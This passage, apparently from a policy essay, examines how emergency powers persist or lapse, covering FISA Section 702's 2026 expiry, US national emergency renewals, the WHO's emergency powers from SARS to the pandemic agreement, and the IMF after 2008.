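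Congress made 14 of the 16 sections permanent the first time they were due to expire, and the other two ended after more than 18 years. Some of the 14 were fairly uncontroversial, so this doesn't mean that Congress readily approved 14 dangerous powers. The lapse of Section 215 is also weak evidence about the effect of sunset clauses, because by then a leak had discredited the phone program, a court had ruled against it, and the NSA had stopped using its replacement.

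### The lapse of Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is a harder test, because the intelligence agencies say they depend on it. It lets them make American communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. The agencies had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), by the anoni.net community. They also collect messages between those targets and Americans, which the FBI can search without a warrant.

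In October 2001 George W. Bush secretly told the NSA to intercept some international communications without court orders. After *The New York Times* revealed the program in December 2005, Congress authorized such surveillance through a temporary law in 2007 and then Section 702 in 2008. As with the WHO's travel warnings during SARS, the executive acted first and the body overseeing it approved the practice later.

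Congress gave Section 702 a sunset clause, then renewed the law in 2012 and 2018. In December 2023 it extended the law by four months through the annual defense bill. The renewal of April 2024 lasted two years, and people still disagree about whether it limited the power. The House Intelligence Committee Democrats say it contained more than 50 reforms to protect Americans and improve the FBI's poor compliance record. Goitein (2026) objected in testimony to Congress that it also vastly expanded the range of companies and organizations that the government can compel to help. Both claims may be true. The anoni.net article reports that the FBI's searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, but those figures don't measure how many businesses an order could now reach.

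After another short extension, the law came up for renewal in June 2026. Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing official loyal to him, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily, and Democratic support for the law collapsed (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). A procedural vote in the Senate failed when seven Republicans joined the Democrats (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026). A short extension then failed in the House on June 11 (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026), and Section 702 expired the next day. Trump soon refused to support restoring it unless Congress also passed an unrelated voting bill (Viviani, *Trump won't back FISA renewal unless Save America Act passed too*, 2026).

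The surveillance continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that orders issued before the repeal remain valid until they expire. The secret court had reportedly approved a year of collection in March, and the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute critical of the program, calculates that collection can continue until March 17, 2027. Companies must still cooperate. In 2008 the same court held that it kept its authority over orders issued under the earlier temporary law after that law expired.

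Once the orders run out, the government will generally have to show a judge probable cause that each target is a foreign power or its agent. It may look for another route first. In June the Republican senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley urged the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. The program would then run on the president's own authority, as it did when it started in 2001.

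Sunset clauses require supporters of a power to win a vote to keep it. Opponents need both chambers and usually the president to withdraw a permanent power, but only one of the three to stop a renewal. This probably explains why Section 702 lapsed even though many legislators in both parties wanted to keep it. A power can also expire for reasons unrelated to whether anyone still needs it, such as distrust of a single appointee.

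Supporters can still attach a renewal to a bill that Congress has to pass, as they did in December 2023. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to do this again with the defense bill before the new Democratic majority takes office. More than 25 civil society groups objected, and as of November 18 legislators had not settled the matter. Section 702 was therefore still operating at the start of December, although it had been formally repealed.

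### Emergencies that presidents renew

Roosevelt's banking emergency of March 1933 was still formally in force 40 years later. A Senate committee discovered it and three others in 1973, as Little recounts for History.com. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to end them. The act requires the president to declare an emergency openly and renew it every year to keep it in force. A declaration gives the president access to more than 100 special powers in other laws.

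Annual renewal has become routine. In January 2019, 31 of the 58 emergencies declared since 1979 were still in effect (Fortune (2019)). The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* later counted 48 in force. Jimmy Carter declared the oldest in November 1979 over the Iran hostage crisis.

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, updated in June 2026, lists what happened to each emergency. Of the 33 that presidents declared between November 1979 and September 14, 2001, 23 had ended and nine were still being renewed, including the one for the September attacks. One from 1980 seems never to have been ended or continued. Presidents do end emergencies when policy changes, as they did for South Africa in 1991 and Libya in 2004, but some emergencies that ended were replaced by new ones. Presidents declared an emergency over export controls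 six times between 1983 and 2001, and the sixth is still in effect.

Even a missed renewal deadline may not end an emergency in practice. The center notes that one of the Iran emergencies technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal came late. The government then renewed it as if it had never lapsed.

The total can mislead, since most of these emergencies freeze the property of particular foreigners and barely affect anyone else. They are closer to ordinary foreign policy than to wartime government. The act's weakness matters more when a president uses the act at home.

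As first written, the act let Congress end an emergency without the president's agreement. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in another case that Congress can't exercise power this way, and Congress changed the act to require a resolution that the president can veto. In 2019 Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border wall that Congress had declined to fund in full. Both chambers voted to end it, but Trump vetoed the resolution. The House voted 248 to 181 to override the veto, well short of the two thirds needed. Congress did end the Covid-19 emergency by resolution in April 2023, but President Joe Biden signed the resolution and had already planned to end the emergency a month later. The act also tells Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, but for decades Congress didn't do this.

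Presidents mostly restrained themselves before 2019, and Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, finds surprisingly little abuse until then. Leaving aside economic sanctions, presidents had declared only five emergencies under the act, all after sudden events such as Hurricane Katrina. In 2019 the president declared one over unlawful border crossings, which were not a sudden event. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, recalls Justice Jackson's warning in 1952 that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". In the usual ratchet a shock leads to a new power, but here the president declared an emergency to use a power that already existed.

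### The tariff ruling

The same thing happened on a larger scale in 2025. Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and over trade deficits that he called "large and persistent". He then imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president "regulate" imports during an emergency. At one point the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145%.

On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorize tariffs. The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. The act lists many things a president may do but doesn't mention tariffs, and no president before Trump had used it to impose any in half a century.

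The ruling bears directly on the claim that precedents accumulate. The 1977 act descends from the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, which Roosevelt used to close the banks. Richard Nixon put a surcharge on imports in 1971, and an appeals court later upheld it under the 1917 act. The government's defenders relied on this history and on older wartime cases, but the Court called the link an "attenuated chain of inferences" and refused to follow it. As Gross and Ní Aoláin would expect, a precedent from one crisis could be cited in the next, but the judges didn't have to accept it.

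The justices agreed less about emergencies in general. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Congress must say so clearly when it delegates a power this important, even in emergency laws. Only two other justices joined that part of his opinion. The three liberal justices reached the same result through an ordinary reading of the statute.

The Court ruled on what an emergency permits but did not decide whether one existed. Its ruling also came about a year after the first of these tariffs. *Trump administration employs new legal paths for tariffs after Supreme Court defeat* (Kurtzleben, 2026) reports that by July the administration was using other laws to impose tariffs, so the importers' win did not end tariffs.

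### Ackerman's escalator

The constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a stronger limit in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). An emergency would end automatically unless legislators renewed it about every two months, and each renewal would need more votes than the last. South Africa's constitution has a milder version that requires a simple majority for the first extension and 60% for every later one. The table shows Ackerman's thresholds as votes in a full Congress.

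| Stage | Share required | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week or two | None; the executive acts alone | – | – |
| First approval | Majority | 218 | 51 |
| First renewal | 60% | 261 | 60 |
| Second renewal | 70% | 305 | 70 |
| Every later renewal | 80% | 348 | 80 |

Support for emergency measures does tend to fall over time, which is what Ackerman's escalator relies on. The House passed the Patriot Act in October 2001 with 84% of the vote (357 to 66). In December 2005, only 59% voted for the bill that made most of its expiring sections permanent. The 2024 renewal of Section 702 received 65%. The escalator would have stopped the 2005 bill at the first renewal and the 2024 bill at the second. This is only a rough guide, because Ackerman designed the escalator for short emergencies rather than standing surveillance laws, and legislators might vote differently if the thresholds were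 higher.

Vermeule argues in *Self-Defeating Proposals* that Ackerman's diagnosis undermines his remedy. Legislators who are too frightened or deferential to control the president are unlikely to pass a law that does so, and those willing to pass it need it less. The escalator would also be legally vulnerable, because Ackerman wanted to enact it as an ordinary statute, which a later Congress could repeal or bypass by a simple majority with a president eager to sign.

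The objection is weaker if legislators act in a calm period to bind themselves in a later crisis. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in such a period, two years after Watergate forced Nixon to resign. Later events give more support to Vermeule. Congress ignored its duty to review emergencies, and after the 1983 ruling it accepted a version of the act that let the president veto a resolution ending an emergency. An escalator written into the Constitution would be harder to evade, but an amendment needs two thirds of both chambers and three quarters of the states.

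A high threshold also gives power to whoever can withhold the last few votes. At 80%, 21 senators could end emergency powers while the threat was still real, or demand something unrelated in exchange for their support, as Trump did with the voting bill. Ackerman accepts that risk because he thinks a permanent emergency is worse. Someone who expects the next threat to last for years could reasonably disagree.

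## The World Health Organization from SARS to the pandemic agreement, 2003–2026

In an emergency, the WHO can publish what it knows about an outbreak and advise people how to respond, but it cannot detain anyone, tax imports or close a border. Either its reports or its advice can greatly reduce a country's trade and tourism, so governments tightly controlled what it published until 2003, when its staff exceeded the rules during the SARS epidemic. Member states rewrote the rules in 2005 and have argued about them after every large epidemic since.

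Those members meet every year in the World Health Assembly, which sets policy. As at the IAEA, a Director-General runs the Secretariat.

### The rules of 1969

*From International Sanitary Conventions to Global Health Security* (Fidler, 2005) traces the International Health Regulations of 1969 back to 1851, when European governments first met to discuss how to keep out diseases such as cholera without obstructing trade. The 1969 rules had the same aim. A government had to report outbreaks of certain diseases on its territory to the WHO, and in return other governments promised not to restrict trade and travel more than the rules allowed. After smallpox came off the list in 1981, only cholera, plague and yellow fever remained, the three diseases discussed at the 1851 conference.

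Governments regularly broke both halves of the bargain. They hid outbreaks for fear of losing trade, and other governments often reacted to the news more harshly than the rules permitted. The WHO could do little about this because it could act only on information from the government concerned. Fidler found a single exception, in 1970, when the Director-General announced a cholera outbreak that Guinea had not reported and admitted that the Regulations did not support the announcement.

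The WHO had even less authority over diseases that were not on the list. In the 1980s some governments began to require travelers to show certificates that they did not have AIDS. The WHO argued that the Regulations prohibited such certificates, but governments generally ignored it.

The Regulations should have been easy to update, because new health regulations bind every WHO member that doesn't reject them in time, without needing each parliament's approval. But rich countries had lost interest in infectious disease after making great progress against it at home, while the WHO and poorer countries were more concerned with vaccination and basic health care.

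### A revision that stalled

AIDS and the return of diseases such as tuberculosis led the World Health Assembly to ask the Director-General in May 1995 to revise the International Health Regulations. A draft of January 1998 replaced the list of diseases that governments had to report with a list of syndromes, such as acute respiratory illness. It also proposed a committee that could give binding rulings on whether a country's trade and travel restrictions were justified. The committee proposal was soon dropped. Reporting by syndrome worked poorly in field tests, and in 2001 the WHO proposed that governments report any health risk of urgent international concern, whatever its cause. By then the target date for finishing the revision had slipped from 1998 to 1999, 2000, 2003 and finally May 2004.

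In 1997, without waiting for the new rules, the staff set up what became the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network, which gathered reports from the internet and private organizations as well as from governments. Between January 1998 and March 2002 they used it to identify and investigate 538 outbreaks in 132 countries. WHO officials sometimes claimed that the network operated under the 1969 Regulations. Fidler says they were wrong, because the Regulations did not authorize WHO to use unofficial reports or to collect reports on unlisted diseases.

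The Assembly endorsed this way of working in May 2001. Up to this point the WHO's growth looked more like mission creep than a crisis ratchet, except that the members knew what the staff were doing and approved.

### The SARS response

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a previously unknown form of pneumonia, appeared in China in November 2002. It spread to 32 countries and territories, infected 8,096 people and killed 774 of them. The Chinese authorities at first denied the outbreak, but the WHO learned of it from unofficial sources. The WHO issued a global alert in March 2003, and its Director-General, Gro Harlem Brundtland, declared SARS a "worldwide health threat".

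The Secretariat had no clear authority to criticize China publicly or to issue its travel warnings. The WHO did not normally criticize members in public, and China was within its legal rights to withhold information, because SARS was not on the list of diseases that governments had to report. The warnings began in April and eventually covered places in China, Canada and Taiwan. The WHO did not ask the affected governments for consent. Those governments protested, but they also worked to meet its criteria for lifting the warnings.

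Scholars disagree about how far the WHO broke its own rules during SARS. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen (2014), in *WHO decides on the exception?*, report that some call the episode a narrow transgression and others a major one, while one writer thinks the WHO's constitution, read in light of its purpose, may have justified it. The WHO had given public advice during outbreaks before. In 1998, its Director-General said that banning food imports was the wrong way to fight cholera. But there the WHO was asking governments to restrict trade less, whereas during SARS it urged people to stay away from particular places. The WHO's constitution gives the Assembly the power to make recommendations, and the Secretariat did not consult the Assembly before issuing the SARS warnings.

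In July 2003 the WHO announced that the chain of infection had been broken, and most governments regarded its response as a success. They may have given it too much credit, because SARS was not highly contagious and the same measures might have failed against a virus that spread more easily. The warnings also did not harm most members. Kreuder-Sonnen points out that every other powerful state benefited from the containment of SARS at the expense of China and Canada, which probably made it easier to approve of the Secretariat's actions.

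### What the 2005 Regulations made permanent

In May 2003, while the epidemic was still under way, the Assembly expressed support for the response and called for the revision to be completed. The Secretariat published a full draft in January 2004. More than 500 delegates from over 150 countries began negotiating that November, and they agreed on a text after two more sessions. The Assembly adopted the new Regulations in May 2005, and they came into force in 2007. The table compares them with the earlier rules and with what the WHO did during SARS.

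| | 1969 Regulations | SARS response | 2005 Regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health threats covered | Three diseases by 1981 | A new disease outside the rules | Any serious health risk that could spread between countries |
| Sources the WHO may use | The affected government | Any source | Any source, but the WHO must ask the government to verify the report |
| Sharing information without the government's consent | Not allowed | The WHO did it | Allowed if the government refuses to cooperate and the risk is great enough |
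| Declaring an emergency | No such power | The Director-General called SARS a worldwide threat | The Director-General decides, after consulting a committee and the affected state |
| Travel advice | Fixed limits on what governments could do | Warnings to travelers about named places | Temporary recommendations that do not bind governments |

Governments must now assess whether an unusual health event has serious effects, is unexpected, could spread abroad or could lead to restrictions on trade or travel. If at least two of these are true, they must notify the WHO. They must always report smallpox, polio, SARS and new types of human influenza. They also promise to maintain laboratories and other services good enough to detect outbreaks.

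The central new power belongs to the Director-General, who can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" even if the affected government disagrees. The Director-General must first seek the views of an Emergency Committee of outside experts, but makes the final decision. During an emergency the WHO can issue temporary recommendations, such as screening travelers. These lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews them, a mild form of sunset clause. As with American national emergencies, renewal can become routine. The WHO declared an emergency over polio in May 2014, and it was still in force more than ten years later.

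The Regulations contain no penalties. A government can go further than the WHO advises if it believes its own measures would protect people better, and the WHO can only ask it to reconsider. The WHO must also tell a government where an unofficial report about its country came from, unless it has a good reason to keep the source confidential. Benvenisti (2020), in *The WHO*, thinks this discourages whistleblowers.

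### Did states refuse to equip the WHO?

Benvenisti sees the 2005 Regulations as a missed opportunity. He distinguishes coordination problems from cooperation problems. In a coordination problem, everyone gains by following a common rule once they have agreed on it, as when doctors adopt the same name for a disease. In a cooperation problem, each government does better by cheating while the others comply, so someone has to monitor them and enforce the rules. The WHO's founders designed it mainly for coordination and expected governments to follow scientific advice.

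Pandemics also require cooperation, but several things make it difficult. A government that reports an outbreak early protects its neighbors but may lose trade. Pandemics hurt some countries much more than others, and they are rare, so governments have few chances to reward or punish one another's behavior. The WHO acted a little like an enforcer during SARS, but Benvenisti argues that its members chose in 2005 not to give it the tools to do so again.

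He attributes this to a conflict between richer and poorer countries. Richer countries wanted the WHO to learn about outbreaks abroad without relying on local governments, but they didn't want it to judge their border closures. Poorer countries wanted the WHO to rely on the information they supplied and to hold governments accountable for blocking trade. Each side weakened the part that would have constrained it, and the final text was weaker than the January 2004 draft.

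Kreuder-Sonnen cites the same Regulations as an example of a ratchet, because they gave the WHO permanent emergency powers when it had previously had almost none. The disagreement is partly about the baseline. The WHO gained a lot of authority in 2005 compared with the 1969 rules, but it lost some compared with its conduct in 2003, because it now had to follow procedures that the Secretariat had done without during SARS. Higgs's diagram shows the same pattern of a steep rise followed by a partial retreat to a level above the old one, so Benvenisti's evidence of retreat doesn't contradict the ratchet.

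Benvenisti's argument shows how little a ratchet may achieve. The WHO gained authority but still could not make governments cooperate.

### How much SARS changed

Most of the powers that the WHO Secretariat is usually said to have seized during the SARS crisis were already in the organization's plans, although the standard account is right that members made them law only afterward. Advisers recommended using unofficial reports in 1995, the staff began using them systematically in 1997, and the Assembly approved the practice in 2001. By February 2001 the WHO had proposed covering all serious health risks, and by May 2002, six months before SARS appeared, it had proposed issuing temporary recommendations.

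It is also unclear whether SARS sped up the revision of the Regulations. Before SARS, the WHO planned to finish by May 2004, but it finished in May 2005, so the schedule alone doesn't show that the work went faster. Still, the target had already slipped four times, and there was no complete public proposal for new Regulations until after the epidemic. Fidler calls SARS the "tipping point" and says that the process accelerated afterwards, which seems right. Without SARS, the avian influenza that spread in Asia in 2004 might have provided a similar push.

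SARS probably had its greatest effect on the argument over whether a strong WHO would be useful or dangerous. The Secretariat could now point to an epidemic it had apparently handled well using the kinds of power it was asking for. Kreuder-Sonnen stresses the force of this precedent and says some states approved the new rules only grudgingly. Without SARS, members might have adopted a weaker text or postponed it again.

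Both the member states (the principals) and the Secretariat (their agent) drove this expansion. The members asked for new rules in 1995, before the Secretariat had taken any dramatic action. The Secretariat designed most of the proposals and then acted on its own in 2003, against the wishes of some members. The members later approved its actions and wrote limits into the new rules. They could have refused, but they would have had to explain why the WHO should be less able to respond to the next epidemic than to the last one.

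### The influenza backlash

The Director-General, Margaret Chan, first used the emergency power on April 25, 2009, when a new strain of H1N1 influenza, known as swine flu, was spreading in Mexico and the United States. The WHO publicly named only the chair of the Emergency Committee, to protect the other members from outside pressure. In early May it deleted a statement on its website that pandemics cause "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". On June 11 it declared H1N1 a pandemic, although the disease was no more severe than seasonal flu.

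The declaration had consequences beyond those set out in the Regulations. According to Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen, 22 European governments had signed contracts to buy vaccines if the WHO declared a pandemic. The declaration directly triggered 11 of these contracts, and the governments had to pay for large amounts of vaccine that they never used. The WHO could not order anyone to buy vaccine, but governments had tied their own spending to its decision. An agent can gain influence this way without any change to its mandate.

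When the WHO published the committee's names in August 2010, many members turned out to have close ties to drug companies that had profited from the pandemic. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a body of legislators from across the continent, had already condemned the lack of transparency in a resolution that year. Critics thought the WHO had too much freedom to declare an emergency. An outside committee that reviewed the WHO's response found no evidence of wrongdoing. It also concluded, as Benvenisti notes, that the most important structural weakness of the Regulations was the "lack of enforceable sanctions", which left the WHO with too little power over governments once it had declared an emergency.

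Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen use the episode to illustrate what they call the "emergency trap", in which emergency powers make it easier to treat the next problem as an emergency and give officials a reason to do so. They suggest that a body of member states should declare the emergency and the Director-General should then choose the measures. This would guard against false alarms but could delay the response to a real emergency. The members have not adopted the idea.

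Later events don't fit the trap very well. From 2013 the WHO repeatedly convened a committee on MERS, a deadly respiratory disease from the Middle East, and each time decided against declaring an emergency. In 2014 it waited until August to declare one over Ebola in West Africa, more than four months after Guinea reported the outbreak. An agency eager to use its powers would presumably have moved faster. The criticism over H1N1 may have made the WHO more cautious, though it had other reasons to hesitate, including the harm a declaration could do to the affected economies.

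The WHO's members kept its emergency power after 2009 despite the backlash. One possible explanation for such outcomes is Kreuder-Sonnen's proportionality theory, in which the survival of emergency powers depends on whether people see them as proportionate. In this case, critics mostly wanted the WHO to be more open about how it reached its decisions, and it has since published the names of committee members at the time of their meetings.

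### Ebola and the emergencies programme

The West African epidemic killed more than 11,000 people, and this time critics accused the WHO of doing too little. Part of the problem was that members had cut the WHO's budget for outbreaks and crises by about half shortly before the epidemic, though its legal powers had not changed.

In May 2016 the Assembly approved a Health Emergencies Programme, which put the WHO's emergency work under a single budget and chain of command. Until then the WHO had mostly given technical advice, but it now took on a larger role in running field operations. The members had also set up a fund that it could draw on as soon as an outbreak began. These changes gave the WHO more responsibilities and staff, but no new power over governments.

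Stronger proposals failed. A panel that assessed the Ebola response in 2015 wanted governments to think of the Regulations as a form of "shared sovereignty", in which each accepts some limits in return for collective protection. Benvenisti observes that the committee reviewing the Regulations recommended no reform to put this into practice. In response to the crisis, members did make a lasting expansion of the services the WHO provided to them, but they gave it no more control over what they did.

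### COVID-19 and the amendments of 2024

The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency over the new coronavirus on January 30, 2020, a week after the Emergency Committee failed to agree on whether to advise one. The WHO recommended against travel bans, but most governments imposed them anyway. Benvenisti, writing that June, accepts that the WHO reacted slowly and gave poor advice about travel, but he puts most of the blame on the states that designed it without any means of getting reliable information from an unwilling government or stopping other governments from acting alone.

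By the time the emergency ended in May 2023, governments had reported about 7 million deaths, some 9,000 times as many as from SARS. The WHO did not emerge with much greater powers, as it should have if bigger shocks reliably produced bigger expansions of authority. Early on, some governments proposed expanding its powers by deleting the word "non-binding" from the definition of its recommendations, but the members dropped the idea.

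The amendments the Assembly adopted on June 1, 2024 are more modest. They let the Director-General declare a "pandemic emergency", a second, higher level of alarm. They also require each government to name an authority responsible for applying the Regulations, and they set up a committee of member states to help with implementation. The committee can't punish anyone, and the WHO's recommendations are still only advice. Governments also agreed to do more to get medical products to countries that need them. Developing countries had demanded this after rich ones bought most of the early vaccines.

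The amendments took effect on September 19, 2025 for every country that had not rejected them. The United States rejected them in July 2025, saying that they threatened its right to make its own health policy, and Italy rejected them too. The United States had been one of the reform's main sponsors until the change of president reversed its position. In January 2022, the Biden administration had proposed a set of amendments, mostly to make governments report outbreaks faster.

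The way members consent probably affects how far new powers spread. The WHO's rules treat silence as acceptance, so a government has to act to stay out, whereas it has to act to join the IAEA's Additional Protocol. This may help explain why the 2005 Regulations apply to nearly every country while the protocol still has large gaps in coverage.

### A pandemic agreement without its annex

Governments also negotiated a separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, which the Assembly adopted on May 20, 2025. The WHO describes it as legally binding, but it will bind only countries that ratify it, and it needs 60 ratifications to come into force. Most of its obligations, such as preparing for pandemics and sharing technology, fall on governments. Negotiators added a clause stating that nothing in the treaty gives the WHO authority to impose lockdowns, vaccination or travel bans, or to change any country's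 laws. They did so partly to answer widespread claims that the treaty would let the WHO take over national health policy.

Countries cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens in return for better access to the vaccines and drugs that companies develop from them. During a pandemic, participating manufacturers would offer the WHO 20% of their production, at least half of it as a donation.

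The argument goes back to 2006, when Indonesia objected to supplying flu viruses for vaccines that poorer countries could not afford. Members later agreed on a sharing arrangement for influenza, though Benvenisti says its results have been limited. The same conflict now holds up the annex, because some governments that want fast access to pathogens don't want to guarantee much in return. If the system works, it could solve part of the cooperation problem without penalties, because countries would gain something by reporting outbreaks.

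The members had planned to adopt the annex in May 2026 but could not agree on it in time. In July they decided they needed more talks, according to the WHO (2026). They met again in September and again made progress without finishing, according to the WHO's *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (2026). Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that governments had yet to settle which pathogens the system would cover, which laboratories and databases would take part, and whom its advisory group would report to. Ramakrishnan writes for the Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries, and says several delegations saw no reason to rush.

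Others worried about the delay. An architect of the original agreement warned that it could endanger the process (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). In November France's ambassador for global health, Anne-Claire Amprou, joined the leadership of the talks (Cullinan, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, 2026). After two weeks of negotiations that month, the Brazilian ambassador Tovar da Silva Nunes said governments had made considerable progress on access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026).

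The new target is the May 2027 Assembly, according to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). The agreement was therefore not yet open for signature at the start of December 2026, more than six years after the pandemic began. The SARS revision took ten years, so a late treaty may still succeed. But the negotiators in 2003 had an apparent success to build on, whereas many governments now remember the COVID-19 response as a failure. They also disagree about whether the WHO had too much power or too little.

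### The American withdrawal

On January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO, citing its handling of COVID-19 among other reasons. He also ended American participation in the talks on the Pandemic Agreement. Trump had started to withdraw the country in 2020, but Joe Biden reversed the decision before it took effect. The WHO's constitution has no procedure for leaving, but when the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on a year's notice. The withdrawal took effect in January 2026. Argentina announced in February 2025 that it would leave too.

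The United States had been the WHO's largest donor. 林 (2026) reports in *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票*, published by the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, that the WHO cut its basic budget for 2026–2027 by 21%, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and merged 76 headquarters departments into 34. The WHO had 9,401 staff at the start of 2025 and has since lost 2,371, about a quarter, through layoffs and voluntary departures. China promised an extra $500 million over five years, but 17 months later 林 could find no record of any payment.

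In the autumn of 2026, the American government also blocked a United Nations declaration on pandemic preparedness, partly because of the unfinished dispute over pathogens and drug patents, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *United States blocks UN pandemic preparedness declaration* (2026). The site belongs to a Trotskyist political organization and is hostile to the Trump administration.

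The WHO's members have not repealed the main powers they gave it in 2005. The Director-General can still use unofficial reports, declare an emergency and issue recommendations, and the 2024 amendments added a higher level of alarm. The United States could not have removed those powers alone, but it could leave and withdraw its funding. The WHO's formal authority therefore grew slightly when the amendments took effect in September 2025, while the organization was losing many of the staff needed to exercise it. A later American government could rejoin and restore the funding, but replacing the experienced staff would take longer.

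## The International Monetary Fund after the 2008 financial crisis

After the 2008 financial crisis, the members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) gave it several times as much money to lend, but very little new authority over themselves. The WHO, by contrast, had lost money and staff by 2026 but kept its formal powers.

The Fund lends to governments that are running short of foreign currency, usually on condition that they change their economic policies. It also reviews every member's economy, normally once a year, in an Article IV consultation. The Fund calls this monitoring surveillance. Each of its 191 members pays a sum called a quota, which depends roughly on the size of its economy and largely determines its votes. An Executive Board representing the members approves loans and policies, and a Managing Director runs the staff. Some major decisions need 85% of the votes, so the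 United States, which holds over 16%, can block them alone.

### A lender with few borrowers

Many governments in Asia and Latin America resented the conditions the Fund had attached to its loans in the crises of the late 1990s. They built up their own reserves, and Brazil and Argentina repaid their debts early. The Fund paid its staff largely from the interest on its loans, so its income fell as lending shrank. In 2006 Mervyn King, governor of the Bank of England, described its role in the monetary system as obscure. Early in 2008 management planned to cut about 380 posts, more than a tenth of the total.

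According to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Response to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2014), when the crisis began, the Fund's resources were at a historic low relative to the world economy, and the job cuts had driven out many experienced staff. Some large emerging economies also doubted that the Fund had the legitimacy to lead, because they had little say in running it.

Management tried to expand the Fund's authority in the calm years before the crisis, but a single powerful member, China, forced it to retreat. Bossone (2024), in *The IMF's Integrated Surveillance Decision*, a background paper for the evaluation office, describes how Managing Director Rodrigo de Rato pressed members in 2006 to revise their 1977 rules on exchange rates, mainly because of the growing trade imbalance between the United States and China. The Board adopted new rules in 2007, but support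 for them soon collapsed. China resisted a likely finding that its currency was badly misaligned, and its consultations with the Fund stopped for three years. In 2009 the next Managing Director, Dominique Strauss-Kahn, ended the deadlock by no longer requiring staff to make that formal judgment.

### From $250 billion to $1 trillion

In April 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of large rich and emerging economies, agreed in London to triple the Fund's lending resources to $750 billion. The Fund already had about $250 billion. Members would lend it another $250 billion at once, of which Japan had promised $100 billion. They would then fold these loans into a standing credit line, the New Arrangements to Borrow, which would grow by up to $500 billion. Because that $500 billion included the initial loans, the total was $750 billion, not the $1 trillion given in some accounts.

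The second total includes a later round of pledges. In 2012, with the euro area in trouble, a group of members that did not include the United States pledged another $456 billion. The three sums add up to about $1.2 trillion, but the evaluation office puts the Fund's credit capacity in 2013 at about $1 trillion. The gap probably exists because the Fund can't lend everything members pledge. It has to keep a reserve, and borrowers have no use for some members' currencies.

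The G20 also backed the creation of $250 billion in special drawing rights (SDRs), a reserve asset that the Fund distributes to its members in proportion to their quotas. A government can exchange its SDRs for dollars or euros held by another member. The allocation increased the world's stock of SDRs tenfold, but the new SDRs belonged to the members and did not increase the amount the Fund could lend.

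The Fund's ordinary lending, excluding cheap loans to poor countries, rose from almost nothing to about $400 billion in 2008–13. The Independent Evaluation Office found that the Fund made larger loans than in earlier crises, paid out more of the money early, and attached fewer conditions. The Fund was involved in many more countries but typically demanded less of each than it had in Asia a decade earlier. Its lending figures, like the national budgets in earlier studies of the ratchet, are therefore a poor measure of its authority.

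### The G20, the Board and management

The G20 has no legal authority over the Fund. The Fund has its own committee of ministers, the International Monetary and Financial Committee, which represents every member. But the G20's leaders took charge of the response to the crisis in November 2008, and Bossone's paper does not include the committee among the forces that later changed the Fund's surveillance.

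The G20's informal requests were hard to refuse. The evaluation office calculates that G20 countries held 63.4% of the votes on the Board and that other European Union members, which the EU represents in the G20, held another 13.6%, for a total of 77%. Directors from countries outside the group repeatedly asked for assurances that the Board would consider any work for the G20 before the G20 did. Other directors thought that access to heads of government would give the Fund's advice more weight. As in the Security Council, some of the members were steering a body that formally answered to all of them.

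The Fund also influenced the G20, which has no permanent staff and relied on the Fund's economists for analysis. By November 2008 the Fund had proposed that governments with room in their budgets increase spending or cut taxes by a total of 2% of world output. The evaluation office judges this advice timely and influential.

The Fund's next major advice was worse. In 2010 it endorsed plans to reduce deficits in several of the largest rich economies, and it urged Germany to begin by 2011 as an example to its neighbors. The evaluation office thinks this was premature, because the recovery turned out weaker than the Fund had forecast. The Fund began to change its mind in 2012, partly because its own research showed that reducing deficits would hurt growth more than it had assumed. The Fund could only try to persuade these governments, because they weren't borrowing from it.

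The G20 created the Financial Stability Board, a forum of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, and asked the Fund to join. Some of the Fund's directors feared that membership would compromise its independence. The Fund's Executive Board agreed to join only on the condition that the Fund could opt out of any decision that conflicted with its own rules.

### Four new or wider tasks

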